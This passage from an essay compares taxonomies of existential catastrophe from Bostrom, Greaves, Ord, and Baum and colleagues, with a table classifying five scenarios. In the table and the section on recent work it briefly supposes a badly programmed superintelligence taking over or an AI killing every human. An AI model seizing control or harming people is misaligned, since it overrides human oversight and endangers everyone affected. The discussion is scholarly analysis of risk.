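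In practice, the two approaches may agree more often than these cases suggest. In a forum discussion of *Against Maxipok*, a summary of *Beyond Existential Risk*, one commenter suggests that most permanent changes that move us away from the best outcomes leave less than 10 percent of the value. If so, most of them are existential catastrophes on either approach. Another commenter thinks that rival powers could agree not to end the world much more easily than they could agree on what it should become. Such an agreement would need a plain description of what to avoid, and extinction suits that purpose far better than a percentage of expected value.

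### What permanence adds

Neither Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition nor Greaves's basic condition requires the loss to be permanent. Greaves uses an unrealistic case, "Short-lived astronomical suffering", to show why someone might want to add that requirement. In this century, a powerful sadist creates more people than we can expect to live from 2200 onward, and all of them are tortured without relief. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 life returns to normal. If there are enough victims, expected value falls by as much as it would in an extinction.

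Humanity can still reach maturity and do well after that, so the case doesn't belong in any of Bostrom's classes. It also falls outside Greaves's preferred definition, which requires the *permanent* loss of a large fraction of expected value. She prefers this definition because the realistic dangers all reduce well-being across the whole future, and a narrower definition keeps attention on them. A considerable drawback is that an event as bad as extinction doesn't count as an existential catastrophe if it is temporary.

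The requirement also brings back the puzzle about the regime, because if permanence depends on what actually happens, a dictatorship that people overthrow against the odds was never an existential catastrophe. We could instead call a loss permanent if, given the evidence available when it occurs, we should expect the value of the future to remain much lower at every later date. This test counts the loss from the dictatorship as permanent, but not the loss from the sadist's crime.

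A nuclear standoff could also count as an existential catastrophe. Suppose it has an even chance of ending in human extinction. At its height, expected value is half what it was before, and so is the expected value at every later date. With a 50 percent threshold, the standoff is a borderline existential catastrophe even if it ends peacefully two weeks later without any deaths. A 90 percent threshold excludes the standoff but still includes the dictatorship with its 1 percent chance of escape.

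## Earlier and later classifications compared

People who agree about values and outcomes can still disagree about a case because they use different classifications. Bostrom published two classifications before his 2013 scheme, and other writers have since divided the categories differently.

### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

In 2002 Bostrom divided existential risks into four categories. He took the names partly from T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men", in which the world ends with a whimper instead of a bang, and partly from the title of a book on general relativity by the philosopher John Earman.

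- *Bangs:* Earth-originating intelligent life dies out in a relatively sudden disaster, through an accident or a deliberate act of destruction.
- *Crunches:* Human life continues in some form, but humanity permanently loses its potential to develop into posthumanity.
- *Shrieks:* Humanity reaches posthumanity, but in a form that allows only a very small range of the good things it could have had.
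- *Whimpers:* Humanity becomes posthuman, but its civilization slowly and irreversibly changes until what we value is gone or almost gone.

"Posthumanity" here meant a society of technologically enhanced beings with much greater mental and physical capacities than ours and much longer lives.

Bostrom listed scenarios under each heading, roughly in order of probability, and included "something unforeseen" in every list. Among the bangs, he put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and nuclear war second, with asteroids and runaway global warming at the bottom.

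Bostrom's headings worked better as a survey of dangers than as a strict classification. He listed a badly programmed superintelligence as both a bang and a shriek. He also left a gradual loss of human fertility off the list of bangs because it seemed too unlikely, although his definition of a bang already excluded gradual extinction.

Which outcomes count as shrieks depends partly on people's values, because the category depends on what is desirable. Bostrom considered the view that a posthuman future is desirable largely because people now alive could take part in it. On that view, the roughly 150,000 deaths a day at the time he wrote were part of an ongoing and potentially existential disaster. He did not try to settle whether the view is right. The 2013 scheme also leaves the question open, because someone who holds this view could still call a future without today's people dismally flawed.

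### Four families of futures

In 2009 Bostrom sorted possible futures, good and bad, into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. The families differed in how humanity's level of development changed over time. He preferred the term "technological development" to "progress" because more technology does not necessarily make things better.

The posthumanity family therefore includes every success as well as the shrieks and whimpers of the 2002 classification. A society could qualify through its population size, its life expectancy or its control over what people see and feel, even if nobody had altered human nature. A happy civilization spanning the galaxy and a world that serves one egoist's wishes could both be posthuman.

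Bostrom also noted that a posthuman civilization could fall back into a human condition, whereas extinction is permanent. He thought this would become less likely once humanity had space colonies and had survived the development of certain critical technologies. If a mature civilization permanently lost its good prospects in this way, the loss would normally count as subsequent ruination under the 2013 scheme.

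Bostrom's 2009 classification has no separate family for unrecovered collapse. He said that such a collapse would be an existential disaster but found it hard to imagine a plausible case, so he turned to what would happen to a civilization that did rebuild. In 2013 he made unrecovered collapse a subclass of permanent stagnation, alongside recurrent collapse and plateauing.

### What changed by 2013

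The 2002 definition of existential risk covered any outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The 2013 definition adds that extinction must be premature and that the lost potential must be for *desirable* development. The word "premature" excludes humanity's eventual death in an exhausted universe, which Bostrom had to rule out separately in 2002.

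Bostrom also changed how he rated lesser disasters. The 2002 grid had two levels of intensity, endurable and terminal. A Nazi-style empire that ruled the world for a decade counted as endurable because humanity could eventually recover. In the 2013 grid, a short-lived global tyranny is rated crushing, and its short duration limits its scope rather than its severity. This is an improvement because the rating no longer makes a decade of terror sound mild for the people living through it.

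The 2013 classification includes both sudden and gradual extinction. If the survivors of a war dwindled away over two centuries, it would class the case as human extinction. In the 2002 classification, the case would be neither a bang, which is sudden, nor a crunch, in which human life continues.

The 2013 class is also narrower in one way, because it includes only extinction before maturity. A disaster that suddenly killed everyone in a posthuman civilization would be a bang under the 2002 definition, but in the 2013 classification it would be subsequent ruination if the civilization was mature.

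The 2013 scheme replaces the 2002 criterion of posthumanity with technological maturity, which moves some cases into the class for stalled development and others out of it. A society whose people live for 1,000 years and are far more intelligent than we are, but whose rulers have permanently stopped research well below the feasible maximum, is already posthuman. In the 2002 scheme it could therefore be a shriek but not a crunch, while in the 2013 scheme it is permanent stagnation. A society whose machines could quickly supply any feasible technology, but which has irrevocably decided never to enhance its members, looks like a crunch in the 2002 scheme because its people can never become posthuman. In the 2013 scheme it is technologically mature, so its decision is at worst a flawed realization.

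The two main whimpers in Bostrom's 2002 classification fall into different classes in his 2013 one. He had classed both competitive evolution and conquest by aliens as whimpers because both would be slow. Aliens would need a long time to conquer or destroy a civilization spread over many galaxies. The 2013 classification does not depend on speed. It counts evolutionary decay as flawed realization if conditions at technological maturity made it inevitable, and an alien attack as subsequent ruination because it comes from outside and after maturity.

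### Toby Ord's three outcomes

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He uses only three categories, based on what humanity becomes locked into. He describes *extinction* as a world without humans, *unrecoverable collapse* as a world without civilization, and *unrecoverable dystopia* as a world where civilization is intact but locked into a terrible form, "with little or no value".

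Ord's classification has no separate category for subsequent ruination. If aliens killed everyone in a mature civilization, that would count as extinction, and if they enslaved everyone forever, it would count as dystopia. His categories describe only the final state, regardless of how far humanity had developed before reaching it.

Recurrent collapse is harder to classify. Humanity recovers from every collapse except perhaps the last, so no single collapse has to be unrecoverable, but civilization doesn't stay intact either. If the cycle ends with everyone dead, the simplest choice is to classify it as extinction, although this leaves out the very long time humanity had been failing.

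Ephemeral realization has no clear place among Ord's three categories either. In a passage about climate change that Convergence Analysis quotes, Ord dates an existential catastrophe to the point when humanity's potential is destroyed, even if the visible disaster comes much later. On this view, if a flourishing civilization is already certain to decay, the catastrophe has happened even though everyone is still happy. Its category depends on how the decay ends.

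Ord does count a plateau as a catastrophe. He writes that if our potential greatly exceeds the present state of civilization, something that locked in that state would qualify, such as an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress. He compares this to parents who choose not to educate their child, which may cause no immediate suffering but can have terrible long-term results. He would presumably class the plateau as a dystopia, since it is neither extinction nor collapse. But the billion good years in the earlier example have "little or no value" only in comparison with a much larger future, and few people would call them terrible, so "stagnation" describes such a world better.

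Unconsummated realization fits more easily among Ord's dystopias, as in his example of people who replace themselves with unfeeling machines. That world would also have no humans, so even his categories overlap a little.

Ord probably avoids using technological maturity as a dividing line because it would settle in advance what humanity's potential consists of. He deliberately leaves open how the set of possible futures determines that potential. He therefore asks whether humanity has lost its chance of a good future, and technology matters only insofar as it affects that chance. The drawback is that the disagreements about value that Bostrom's descriptive classes partly avoid all become disagreements about what counts as "potential".

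### Trajectories that are not all catastrophes

Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, classify the paths civilization could take over the whole time in which it could continue to exist. The fourteen authors include both Hanson, whose model of a colonization race Bostrom uses, and Torres, who later became one of Bostrom's strongest critics. They distinguish four kinds of path:

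- *Status quo:* Civilization stays broadly similar to its present state into the distant future.
- *Catastrophe:* One or more events do significant harm to civilization.
- *Technological transformation:* Radical breakthroughs put civilization on a fundamentally different course.
- *Astronomical:* Civilization expands beyond the Earth into the accessible parts of the cosmos.

They draw these paths as curves on a graph but leave the vertical axis unlabeled, because people with different ethical views would want to measure different things, such as total well-being, average well-being or the condition of the worst off.

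A lasting status quo is therefore neither a catastrophe nor good by definition. Baum and colleagues point out that if we include farm animals, the world's total value may already be negative, since people slaughtered an estimated 68 billion animals for food in 2012 and many of them suffered in factory farms. They also think the status quo is unlikely to last, because civilization will probably either die out or transform itself long before the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable. Bostrom doubts that a plateau would last too, so the two schemes differ mainly in how they label it.

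Baum and colleagues' category of catastrophe is much wider than Bostrom's. It includes a nuclear war after which survivors rebuild and eventually settle the galaxy. Bostrom's 2013 scheme does not count such a war as an existential catastrophe. Within their category, Baum and colleagues distinguish survivors who have kept agriculture and industry from those who have lost one or both.

This helps distinguish extinction from unrecovered collapse. Estimates of the smallest human population that could survive in the long run range from 150 to 40,000. A group below the minimum might last for generations on a remote island and still die out, so its history is better described as slow extinction than as stagnation.

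A larger group might have to wait a long time before it could farm. Warm periods between ice ages have come about every 100,000 years, and people developed agriculture in only one of the last three. Baum and colleagues use one in three as a rough starting estimate of the share of warm periods suitable for farming, though they warn that the data are too sparse to be reliable. On that estimate, survivors who missed the present warm period would wait around 300,000 years on average for another suitable one. At the upper limit on natural extinction risk used earlier, they would have about a 29 percent chance of dying out first. But greenhouse gases may extend the present warm period by 30,000 to 500,000 years, which might give people much longer to restart farming, if the warmer climate doesn't prevent it.

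The four kinds of path can overlap, since a technological breakthrough may lead to a catastrophe or to expansion into space. None of them corresponds to flawed realization. A galaxy full of unconscious machines and a galaxy full of happy people would both be on astronomical trajectories.

Baum and colleagues also keep the classification separate from the question of what to do. They give the example of someone who values all welfare equally, whenever it occurs. This person should give priority to preventing extinction if extinction is the only thing that could change the long-term path, and to improving people's lives in the near term if nothing we do now can affect that path. Bostrom's classes, by contrast, are the futures that followers of maxipok should avoid.

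### Five scenarios in five schemes

The columns headed with years in the table below show Bostrom's own schemes. Some entries are inferred from the definitions, especially those for the 2009 families and those in the last two columns.

| Scenario | 2002 | 2009 | 2013 | Ord | Baum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear war soon kills everyone | Bang | Extinction | Human extinction | Extinction | Catastrophe |
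| A regime halts technology forever | Crunch | Plateau | Permanent stagnation | Dystopia | Status quo, or catastrophe if the takeover does great harm |
| A badly programmed superintelligence takes over | Bang or shriek | Extinction or posthumanity | Usually flawed realization | Extinction or dystopia | Technological transformation and catastrophe |
| An evolutionary race destroys what we value | Whimper | Posthumanity | Flawed realization | Probably dystopia | Technological transformation or astronomical |
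| Hostile aliens wipe out a mature civilization | Whimper | Posthumanity, then extinction | Subsequent ruination | Extinction | Astronomical, then catastrophe |

Only the nuclear war is easy to classify in every scheme. The superintelligence is the hardest because the schemes differ on whether a machine that kills everyone has ended humanity or replaced it.

### The classes in recent work

A small sample of works published between 2024 and 2026 suggests that authors now tend to use parts of the 2013 scheme instead of all four classes, though others may well use the whole scheme.

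Cremer and Kemp (2024) discuss Bostrom's typology mainly to criticize the values behind it. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) concentrates on extinction, probably in large part because researchers can study it without agreeing on which futures are good. But a study limited to extinction would miss a permanent dictatorship, which kills only some people.

"Extinction" in this literature also includes a takeover by an AI that kills every human, which the 2013 scheme would more likely count as a flawed realization. Anyone who uses one author's probability of extinction in the other's classification will therefore misclassify some futures.

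MacAskill's 2025 essays combine the worst cases from all four classes into one category and give much more attention to futures that Bostrom would call OK outcomes. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) goes further and disputes maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximizing the probability of an OK outcome, which made the boundary around the four classes so important.

Permanent stagnation has remained a concern, though often under other names. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) covers lasting collapse. Bostrom warned in 2026 that a pause in AI development could become a permanent ban, which is one way humanity could plateau.
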